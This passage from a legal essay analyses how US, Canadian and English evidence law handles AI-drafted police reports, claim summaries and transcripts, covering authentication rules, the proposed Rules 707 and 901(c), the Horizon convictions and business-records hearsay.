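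Records-continuum theory gives the objection more weight. Frank Upward and Sue McKemmish developed it in Australia in the 1990s, in place of the older view that a record is active, then dormant, then historical. They describe four dimensions, which can all be present at once. People create a trace of some activity, capture it along with its context, organise it into an institution's memory, and make it available to the wider society. On this account a record is never quite finished. The street-stop report gains new context when a prosecutor relies on it and again when a defence lawyer plays the video beside it. Several people and systems can contribute to a record, so nobody has to identify a single author. The department's duty to document begins when the model produces the text, before the officer signs.

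Continuum theorists and other writers on archives also pay attention to who decides what survives. *What is Past is Prologue*, a history of archival ideas, cites the French historian Jacques Le Goff on how those in power have decided who could speak in archival records and who stayed silent. The department makes a small decision of that kind when it leaves a draft-saving option switched off, and the man it stopped has no say in it.

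The theory is less useful to a judge, who needs a particular text to rule on. If a record is always changing, its integrity can only be judged against its state at a chosen moment. Duranti's insistence on fixed documents helps here. MacNeil (2004), reflecting on diplomatics as a research method, sees value in using several interpretive frameworks, and the theory and Duranti's approach combine fairly easily. A department could file the machine draft and the signed report as two linked, fixed documents, each with its own date. A lawyer could then compare them to see which sentences the officer had deleted.

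## What must a party show about a record's origin in court?

A lawyer who has both the machine draft and the signed report can show them to a judge, but a court will admit the report on much less evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Most arrests lead to state court, but most states have similar rules.

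### Getting the report admitted as genuine

Under Rule 901(a), the judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. If she puts the chance at 30%, she should still admit the item when a reasonable juror could put it above 50% on the same evidence. The opposing party can still dispute that it is genuine in front of the jury. On many other questions, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, the judge herself must find the fact more likely true than not. Most of the argument about AI evidence involves the difference between these two standards.

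Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. A witness can identify the item from her own knowledge. Under 901(b)(4), a party can rely on the item's contents, internal patterns and other distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances. Under 901(b)(9), a party can describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result", which is how courts usually admit computer output.

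The street-stop report is easy to authenticate. The officer can testify that it is the report she filed. If she has left the force, the case number, her badge number and the match with the dispatch log would probably be enough under 901(b)(4). The report would meet the authentication requirement even if the waistband sentence is false.

Drafting software weakens one argument lawyers make under Rule 901(b)(4), that a document must come from a certain person because it sounds like her or contains details only she would know. Anyone with the recording and the same program could produce a report with the same details in the same style. The case number and login record therefore now matter more than the prose in showing where a report came from.

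Courts apply the low threshold even to contested recordings. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded the video and couldn't establish the video's digital history. The Iowa Supreme Court held that her identification of the room, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand was enough. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

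The party offering a record also chooses what to claim about it. If a prosecutor offers a page as "the report this officer filed", the machine draft is irrelevant to authenticity. The draft would matter if he offered the page as "the officer's own description, in her own words", because a draft containing six of the ten sentences would contradict that claim. He has little reason to claim that much, so Rule 901 rarely requires anyone to explain where the words came from.

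### Certificates and matching hashes

Rule 902 lists items that need no live witness to authenticate them. Under 902(11), a custodian can certify that a document is a record of a regularly conducted activity, using conditions taken from the business-records exception to the hearsay rule. Two later paragraphs, in force since December 2017, cover digital material. Under 902(13), a qualified person can certify a record generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Under 902(14), a qualified person can certify data copied from a device or file if a "process of digital identification" authenticates the copy, usually by checking that its hash matches the original's. The party offering the evidence must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the material.

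In the street stop, a prosecutor could use all three provisions, and none of the certificates the defence received would mention the word "into". The records clerk could certify the report under 902(11), someone who understands Axon's system could certify its log under 902(13), and a technician could certify the copy of the camera recording under 902(14).

The hash comparison starts with whatever file the technician copied, so it would show that the report in court is identical to the one in the records system, but not what text was in Axon's editing window before the officer pasted it. A hash of the machine draft would help only if someone had saved the draft.

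A certificate under 902(13) also leaves the opponent free to argue that the output is unreliable, according to the official note. A qualified person could truthfully certify that Draft One produced a draft from a particular recording, even if the draft falsely said that an officer had turned into a frog.

### When the machine's output is itself the evidence

Courts examine reliability more closely when an expert testifies. Under Rule 702, the party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. If a doctor relies on a diagnostic program, the court examines the program under this rule.

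However, Rule 702 is about witnesses, and a party might offer the program's output without a witness who understands it. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) contains the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School, who finds that the existing rules mostly suffice but leave this gap. For example, no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

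Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. It comes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes for the federal courts. The version published for comment in August 2025 applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments, according to Law360, a legal news service. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee revised the text in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the revised text in full. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.

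The revised rule would apply when the evidence is a product of artificial intelligence, the proponent offers it without an expert witness, and Rule 702 would govern it if a witness testified to the same thing. The proponent would then have to meet the four requirements, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

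The third condition matters most for records. If a hospital program put a patient's risk of sepsis at 80%, the rule would cover that figure, because a witness would need expertise to give it. The rule would also cover a score predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and an inferred diagnosis, since diagnosis takes medical training. It probably would not cover a plain summary of what people said and did, since any bystander can describe a conversation. "The man reached into his waistband" is also an ordinary observation, so Rule 707 would not cover the most important sentence in the street-stop report, or any of the frog report.

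Some entries are harder to classify. Translating a witness's Vietnamese takes skill, and federal courts treat interpreters as experts for qualification purposes, so the rule might cover a machine translation inside a report. In Dr Sugimoto's case, the answer depends on why the software recorded drug use. The entry was a bad summary, and outside the rule, if the software mistranscribed the patient's words, but it was something like a diagnosis if the software combined the patient's scratched arms with his HIV status. The court would need the transcript and the model's other inputs to decide which rule applied.

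The draft's definition of AI could also cause disputes over whether it covers AI-written text. It comes from a 2020 statute and describes a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" influencing real or virtual environments. Congress wrote it before drafting software was common, and it fits a risk score better than a paragraph of prose. A lawyer could argue that it covers language models because they predict every word they write. The wording allows that reading, though its drafters probably had something else in mind.

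Under the explanatory note to Rule 707, a court applying the rule would usually consider, among other things, "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Axon's product would do badly on these points by default, because it saves no draft and keeps no log of the model version or the instructions. A department that wanted to rely on such software for anything resembling an expert conclusion would do better to turn on saving first.

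Under the note, a court would also consider whether anyone had validated the drafting software in circumstances similar to the case. Tests on quiet traffic stops would therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy in a street fight. The court would also consider whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the software and whether the opponent had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the proponent has not made the required showing, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Nobody can currently explain in detail why a large language model chose "into", so the proponent would need to show a low error rate, which may not have been measured for the audio conditions of the stop.

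### Does undisclosed drafting count as fabrication?

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes but has not approved it. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply when a party challenges an item's authenticity by claiming that generative AI fabricated it "in whole or in part". That party would first have to present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If it did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

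The draft's definition of generative AI covers systems that create synthetic images, video, audio and text. A language model that writes police narratives clearly fits that definition, and it wrote part of the signed report. If the officer told nobody, the man's lawyer might argue that AI had fabricated part of the report and that the prosecutor therefore had to meet the higher standard.

The argument probably fails at the first step because the rule covers challenges to authenticity, and the report is authentic if the prosecutor offers it only as the one the officer filed. The committee's note describes a deepfake as an inauthentic item made with generative AI, so an authentic item isn't a deepfake even if AI made it. A broader reading would also cover every email that someone had asked a model to tidy up, and courts might then have to hold hearings about much of the ordinary paperwork in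 a lawsuit.

Even if the lawyer succeeded at the first step, the prosecutor would probably win at the second. The note warns that testimony from a witness with knowledge is not ordinarily enough, since the witness may honestly mistake a deepfake for the real thing. But the officer can't easily be wrong about whether she filed this report. Her testimony, together with the login record, would show that the report is more likely than not authentic.

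The argument is stronger when the proponent claims more about the record. Suppose a detective uses an AI model to write up an interview, and the prosecutor offers the result as the witness's own statement. If the recording shows that she never said a key sentence, then AI made part of the statement, and that part is not what the prosecutor claims it is. The draft would fit this case fairly well. It would also fit a case in which someone generated a stop report that no officer wrote and slipped it into the file.

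Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed a more broadly worded alternative. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) quotes their version, which would cover evidence that AI has "altered or fabricated". If the challenger showed that a jury could reasonably find that AI had done so, the proponent would have to show that the item's probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. A model that turned "reaching for his waist" into "reached into his waistband" has arguably altered the officer's account. A judge could then compare the sentence with the recording and weigh its value as proof against the harm it might do. This would help the man more than draft Rule 901(c) does, but it would require many more hearings.

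Under either version the challenger has to present evidence first, and for an AI-drafted record the other side usually has the evidence he needs. The man's lawyer can't compare the signed report with a machine draft that the department never saved. A detector might help him a little. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, a flag raised the odds of machine drafting to 2:1, which in theory is enough to support a finding that a machine drafted the report. But he would still have to show that something in the report was inconsistent with its claimed origin.

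He couldn't rely on general suspicion either. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. A lawyer who wanted to read the frog report to jurors would probably meet the same objection unless he could connect that kind of error to this officer's report.

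### Are new rules worth having?

Few judges have faced the problem that draft Rule 901(c) addresses. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 15 of 931 district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges (under 2%) had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). This figure influenced the committee's decision that an amendment was not yet warranted, though the committee wants a text ready in case that changes.

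The survey can count only the fakes that somebody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on convincing recordings of something that never happened, supplied by a confidential informant. The government later dropped the case without explanation on the docket, and the truth came out when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction. The rule-makers learned of it because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, so the case is better evidence that fabrications can go unnoticed than that AI is causing them. The survey also doesn't measure how many AI-drafted reports have passed through these judges' courts, since nobody would call an ordinary police report a deepfake.

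Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need for deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still holds that view. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an article that challenges it. The federal rules rest on an unstated premise that the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, and Wang, Cerrone and Sevier doubt that they can. If they are right, leaving the question to the jury is a poor safeguard. The premise looks weaker still for written records, because readers have no voice or face to examine.

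The dispute over Rule 707 is more practical. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments in the agenda book for its May meeting. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) explains that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

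Opponents also worry that a rule setting conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert would make that evidence look respectable. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicts that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered this objection in a February comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, by pointing out that "the status quo already allows this". She seems right about present law, and the revised text also addresses the worry by ordinarily requiring an expert.

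Once the judge admits a record, the party must still persuade the jury to rely on it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can test AI evidence meaningfully at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. In its note, the committee concedes the difficulty and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

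### What would happen to Rule 901(b)(9)?

Under the committee's note, output that satisfied Rule 702 or 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying 901(b)(9) would not be enough to get the output admitted. Rule 901(b)(9) would therefore no longer affect whether a risk score is admitted, which is a reason to abolish it. Its wording also makes the standard sound stricter than it is. The rule requires a showing that a system "produces an accurate result", but the judge need only find that a jury could reasonably believe it does.

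Grimm and Grossman proposed rewriting the paragraph instead. They would replace "accurate" with "valid and reliable". For output the proponent acknowledges is AI-generated, they would also require a description of the software and evidence that it worked validly and reliably in the specific instance. The evidence about the specific instance is the most useful requirement for records, because a low average error rate doesn't establish how the software performed on one noisy street, while a saved transcript and draft might.

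Abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) would also have drawbacks. Much computer output isn't equivalent to expert opinion, so Rule 707 wouldn't cover it. A time stamp, a login record or the log of a drafting request still needs a route into evidence, and 901(b)(9) is the natural one. The certificate under 902(13) uses the same phrase about an accurate result, so removing one provision and keeping the other would be untidy. The audit trail of an AI-drafted report would probably reach the court through these two provisions, which is a good reason to keep them, perhaps with Grimm and Grossman's additions for AI.

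### The Boston meeting

In May the committee put off both drafts so that technology experts and lawyers in the field could comment on them in the autumn. Furman wanted their views on whether a deepfake rule was needed now, later or at all, and on whether it should cover all AI or only generative AI. The meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026, the date given in PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

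Neither draft has become law. IBTimes UK reported the next day that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish whether recordings are genuine. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the Boston meeting, treats the original Rule 707 as a proposal that did not survive public comment.

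Delay is likely even if the committee continues. It has agreed that the revised Rule 707 would need a new round of publication, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The parent committee, which has to approve any publication, next meets on 5 January 2027. For now, a lawyer who wants to know where a sentence came from has to work with the current Rules 901, 902 and 702.

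### Canada looks at the system

Canadian law puts more weight on the system in which a document was kept. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be, much as under the American rule. Section 31.2 replaces the old demand for an original with a further requirement that the party prove the integrity of the "electronic documents system" that recorded or stored the document, or rely on a presumption.

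Section 31.3 makes integrity fairly easy to show. A court presumes it if there is evidence that the computer was operating properly at the relevant times, or that any fault didn't affect the document, and there is no other reasonable ground for doubt. The court also presumes integrity when the document comes from the opposing party's system. Someone suing a hospital can therefore offer the hospital's own notes against it without first proving that its computers worked. A third presumption covers documents stored in the ordinary course of business by someone who is not a party to the case.

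The Act defines the system to include any procedures for recording or storing documents, and section 31.5 lets a court consider standards and usual practices for doing so. This gives lawyers a basis for argument that Rule 901 does not. If a Canadian police force had a policy of saving machine drafts and an officer's draft was missing, opposing counsel could argue that the storage procedure had failed. Without such a policy, the court might look only at the records system into which she pasted the text. That system would pass because it stored the pasted text accurately.

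Canadian judges have begun to deal with deepfake claims under existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes non-binding guidance that warns judges against accepting a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, and against dismissing such claims too readily. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November 2026.

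### England and the Horizon convictions

England, by contrast, dropped its requirement to show that a computer was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required a prosecutor relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it from 2000. Courts then applied the common-law presumption that a machine was in working order unless there is evidence to the contrary.

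By then the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that many sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches, could not explain. The Post Office itself prosecuted hundreds of them, and including other prosecutors' cases there were more than 900 convictions. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

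A sub-postmaster who wanted to rebut the presumption needed evidence that Horizon had gone wrong, but she had only her branch's figures. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors. The man in the street stop would be in a similar position under draft Rule 901(c), because he must produce evidence of fabrication before the department has to prove anything.

The presumption was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Section 69 might not have helped the sub-postmasters. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working, so a Post Office manager might have satisfied the section just as easily. A duty to keep and hand over error logs would probably have helped them more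 than a formal certificate.

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It focused on software-generated evidence and proposed excluding ordinary digital material such as text messages. A machine-drafted police report fits neither category neatly, because software generates the words but a person sends them as her own. The call for evidence did not itself change the law.

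Whatever replaces the presumption will need a different definition of a fault to deal with drafting software. A bug in Horizon made the system do something its designers hadn't intended. A language model that writes "into" where the officer said "for" may be running as intended on a working computer. Evidence that the machine was working properly would then be true, but it wouldn't help the lawyer find out where the word came from.

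## Does a machine-drafted entry count as a business record?

Even after a party proves that a record is genuine, a court may exclude it as hearsay. Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what the person said, and federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies. For example, a neighbour's remark that the light was red is hearsay if a lawyer has a witness repeat it in court to prove that the light was red. The drafters' note reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in evaluating testimony. The neighbour may have seen the light badly, misremembered it or described it loosely, and nobody can cross-examine him.

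Most paperwork is hearsay too, and many cases would be impossible to prove without it. A clerk won't remember a payment they processed three years ago. Courts first made an exception for shopkeepers' account books, and Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence is its modern form. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a textbook chapter, quotes the drafters' four reasons for trusting such records, all of which describe people doing their jobs: staff check the records systematically, routine makes people precise, the business relies on the records, and whoever makes them has a duty to be accurate.

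### One line in a claim file

In an invented case, a storm damages a woman's roof and rain comes through her ceiling. She phones her insurer, which uses an AI tool to transcribe calls and file summaries. The call handler explains that the water damage needs a separate inspection, and she answers, "If that's holding everything up, leave the water part out for now." The tool files the entry "Claimant agreed to withdraw the water-damage claim." The insurer pays for the roof, deletes the recording after 90 days and refuses to pay for the ceiling. When she sues, the insurer offers the entry to prove that she gave up that part of her claim.

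Rule 803(6) has five conditions, (A) to (E). Under (A), someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event.

Timing favors the tool's entries, because it files them within seconds, while a busy handler might write up her calls at the end of a shift. But the insurer could also run the tool on archived recordings after a lawsuit begins. Courts generally accept a recent printout of data that staff entered years ago. The insurer would have a weak argument that a new summary of an old call is the same thing, because the word "withdraw" did not exist anywhere until the tool wrote it. The insurer therefore needs to know both when the call took place and when the tool wrote the summary.

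The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. The tool is not "someone with knowledge", and the handler, who heard the call, may have contributed nothing to the entry. Courts usually require each person who passes information into a business record to have a business duty to do so. The claimant has no such duty to her insurer, so the insurer usually couldn't rely on her as the person with knowledge. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police accident report because it relied on bystanders, who had no duty to tell the officer anything. Firehouse's *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* explains that fire and ambulance reports qualify because a responder with firsthand knowledge makes them. The handler could fill the same role if she read the entry and corrected it, although whether a quick click of approval would be enough is a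 separate question.

Conditions (B) and (C) require that the insurer kept the record in the course of a regular activity and that making such records was its regular practice. A tool that summarises every call meets both more easily than human staff would. But regularity mattered to the drafters because it makes people careful, and a program doesn't become more careful by repeating the same steps. The insurer's reliance on the summaries is better evidence of their reliability. If its staff replay the recording before they refuse any large claim, they evidently don't trust the summary alone.

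K&L Gates' *U-Haul Int'l, Inc. v. Lumbermens Mut. Cas. Co* (2009) describes a Ninth Circuit decision in an insurance dispute that admitted computer-generated summaries of claim-related payments through an employee who knew the record system. Those summaries compiled payment data, so anyone with the data could check them. The insurer in the invented case might also cite *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026). According to Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026), the court placed AI analysis of phone calls within the "ordinary course of business". That phrase comes from the federal Wiretap Act, so the ruling is about whether the company could lawfully listen to the call, and it doesn't help show that a summary of the call is accurate.

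Condition (D) requires a custodian or other qualified witness to show that the record meets the first three conditions, in court or in a written certificate under Rule 902(11). If an AI tool drafted the entry, the standard certificate may be false. A records manager who certifies that "someone with knowledge" made the entry needs to know whether the handler ever looked at it, and she can't find out unless the system logged the review.

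Under condition (E), the court will admit a record that meets the other conditions unless the claimant shows that its source, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, indicate a lack of trustworthiness. The method is a promising ground for challenge. Suppose the insurer's instructions made the tool label every claim as "maintained", "withdrawn" or "escalated". "Leave the water part out for now" fits none of these, so the tool had to choose a wrong label. Her lawyer could show this with the instructions and transcript, but the insurer and its supplier hold both.

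General evidence about AI errors would help her less. Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* describes *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center* (December 2025), in which a court sanctioned a lawyer and his client over a filing that contained quotations from sworn testimony invented by generative AI. The case shows that such software can make up what people said, but like the text-message demonstration in *Peterson*, it has no connection to this dispute. A comparison of 50 other summaries with surviving recordings would be much more persuasive.

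### Is a paraphrase anybody's statement?

The insurer could try to avoid all five conditions by arguing that the entry isn't hearsay. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and US courts have concluded that a machine's own output isn't a statement.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory found alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. Its director testified from the machines' printed results, but the technicians who ran the tests did not appear. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the results weren't hearsay because they came from the machines and not the technicians. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of re-entering the country illegally said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The government responded with a Google Earth image that had a marker at the coordinates the agents had recorded.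 The Ninth Circuit held that the marker would be hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand, but not if the program had placed it automatically from typed coordinates.

Both courts treated doubts about the machine as a matter of authentication, which has a low threshold. internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* describes *Malia v. State Farm*, a July 2025 case in which a federal judge in Tennessee extended this reasoning to a product that uses AI. State Farm relied on a wind report that combined storm models, radar, observations and AI. The judge rejected the policyholder's hearsay objection because the report contained raw machine data. The article warns against applying this reasoning to all generative AI, since a person's assertions may still be that person's statement after software reworks them.

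The claim entry is a mixed case because it begins with human speech. Under Rule 805, a court admits hearsay within hearsay only if each layer meets an exception. The inner layer, what the claimant said on the phone, poses little difficulty because Rule 801(d)(2) excludes a party's own words from the definition of hearsay when the other side offers them against her. Words that withdraw a claim may also have legal effect simply because she spoke them, as "I accept" does in a contract.

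If someone else had made the call, the inner layer of hearsay could keep the entry out. In *Doan Restoration v. Rowe*, summarised by the State Bar of Michigan (2026), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that a recording of a non-party was hearsay and fitted no exception.

The outer layer is the paraphrase. If the handler had typed it, it would be her statement, and the insurer would have to satisfy Rule 803(6). If the tool wrote it, the insurer can cite *Washington* and argue that no person made a statement, so the paraphrase needs no hearsay exception. If that argument succeeded, a trained employee's sentence would face a stricter test than an unchecked sentence from a model. The Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* calls a similar result under California law "the hearsay paradox".

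The two appeals court decisions don't require this result. A program that turns coordinates into a marker performs a calculation with one right answer, but the claimant's remark has no single correct summary. Neither she nor the handler said "agree" or "withdraw".

Courts face a similar problem when a speaker's words pass through an interpreter. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a court may treat an interpreter's words as the speaker's own, depending on factors that include who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how skilled she was, and whether people later acted consistently with the translation. The claim entry would do poorly on these factors. The insurer supplied the tool and benefits from the error, and nobody has shown that the tool handles conditional remarks correctly. If the claimant emailed photographs of her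 ceiling a week later, she did not act like someone who had withdrawn the claim.

Mealey's reports in *Magistrate Judge* (2026) that a federal magistrate judge in Tampa also rejected a translated text message because the translator had relied on AI and had sent the message himself. The judge might have rejected the translation for the second reason alone.

In English criminal law, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 covers representations that are not made by a person but depend for their accuracy on information a person supplied. The party offering such a representation must prove that the information was accurate. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) announces an article that applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbots. Section 129 would cover the output of a program given false figures. It fits the claim entry less well, because the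 claimant's words were accurate and the error came afterwards.

### When the recording survives

A judge who has the audio can avoid most of this argument. In *United States v. Smith* (June 2026), the defendant argued that detectives had kept questioning him after he asked for a lawyer. eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the government's AI transcript had him saying "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge listened to the recording and heard "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Police don't have to stop questioning a suspect who hasn't clearly asked for a lawyer, so the judge refused to suppress the interview. The error favoured the defendant, and without the recording it might have decided that part of his motion.

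According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a federal court in South Carolina declined to use automatically generated transcripts in a 2024 case, *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts*, because they contained errors. The firm expects disputes about the accuracy of AI meeting notes to reach courts soon.

A discrimination suit filed in New Jersey in August 2026 may produce one. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) explains that an AI notetaker kept transcribing a meeting after an employee, Ms Waninger, had left, and then sent her the transcript. In it, a participant hopes that the replacement candidate will be "a relatively strapping young man". If he was speaking for her employer about a matter within his job, she can offer the words against the employer without needing a hearsay exception. The employer could still dispute that he said them, and the recording would again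 be the best answer.

### What American Express could not explain

An insurer that has deleted its recording has to rely on evidence about its system. In *In re Vinhnee* (2005), American Express had little of that evidence. It argued that a bankrupt customer, Vee Vinhnee, should still have to pay his card debts. Vinhnee did not come to the trial, but even so the judge refused to admit the company's electronic account records because its witness couldn't adequately explain the computer system behind them. The judge let the company file a further explanation afterwards, found that inadequate too, and ruled against it. An appellate panel of bankruptcy judges upheld the decision.

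The panel used an eleven-step test by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, paying particular attention to the step that requires the business to have built-in safeguards for accuracy. It wanted to know who could access the database and the program, how the company logged changes, and what backups and audits it ran. The insurer could supply this kind of proof with an audit trail showing that the tool created the entry at 10:42 on the day of the call, that nobody had edited it since, and that only the claims team could have edited it.

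Most courts demand less than the *Vinhnee* panel did, and a lawyer who relies on the decision should expect that objection. The panel was also mainly worried about whether records had changed after they were created. The claim entry was wrong from the start, so a perfect history of later edits would only prove that the insurer had preserved the error. To show how the word "withdraw" got into the entry, the insurer would also have to keep the transcript and the tool's instructions.

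### Records made with a lawsuit in view

A company can also lose the exception if it writes a record for use in litigation. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a state representative two days after a fatal crossing accident, and he died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement under the federal statute that preceded Rule 803(6), arguing that it regularly took statements after accidents. The Supreme Court held that the statement was not a business record because its "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". Courts now usually treat a litigation motive as a sign of untrustworthiness under condition (E).

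An insurer's regular business includes disputes, so *Palmer* does not exclude everything in a claim file. It probably does not exclude a summary of a routine call if the insurer produces one the same way for every caller. A second summary that the insurer orders after the claimant's lawyer writes to it looks much more like the engineer's statement. With AI, the insurer could easily generate ten summaries of one call and keep the one most helpful to its case.

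A prompt can reveal a motive that the finished text does not. In *R v Gibson*, an English case from September 2026, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a victim's interview and had it write her personal statement for the sentencing hearing. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes his prompt, which asked for "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" statement possible. A reader could have compared the statement with the interview and seen that it drew on what she had told police, but only the prompt showed what the officer wanted it to achieve.

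### Police reports

The street-stop report falls under a separate exception for public records, Rule 803(8). The exception covers matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report, but in a criminal case it excludes what law-enforcement officers observed. Prosecutors therefore can't rely on it to use the officer's report as proof that the man reached into his waistband. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, also refused to let prosecutors admit such a report as a business record. Other courts have been more permissive, particularly with routine entries such as serial numbers or when the author testifies.

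The limit protects defendants in criminal trials. In a civil suit over the search, either side could offer factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent showed that they were untrustworthy. A defendant in a criminal case can also offer such findings against the government. A witness's statements to the officer still need their own hearsay exception.

At a criminal trial, then, the officer will usually have to testify, whether she or the model wrote the report. But a sentence the model wrote can still reach the jury. If she no longer remembers the stop, Rule 803(5) lets the prosecutor have the report read aloud, provided she made or adopted it while her memory was fresh and it accurately reflects what she knew. An amendment to Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026, creates another route by letting a jury treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof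 of the facts, even if she did not make it under oath. If she testifies that he reached *for* his waist, the prosecutor could offer the report's "into" as her earlier statement. The judge would then have to decide whether a sentence that the model wrote and she left unchanged counts as her statement.

The hearsay rule largely does not apply when judges decide at preliminary stages whether the police had grounds for an arrest or search, so they can use a police report more freely then. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause in a drink-driving case after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to write the report. That ruling concerned the evidence for an arrest and doesn't decide whether such a report could be a business record.

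### Should AI output count as hearsay?

Jeffrey Bellin, who identified the gap for non-expert witnesses, proposes closing it by widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The abstract on Legal Theory Blog describes the hearsay framework as a way to separate AI evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude. Under that definition, the insurer would need a hearsay exception for the tool's paraphrase, so the paraphrase would lose its advantage over one written by the handler.

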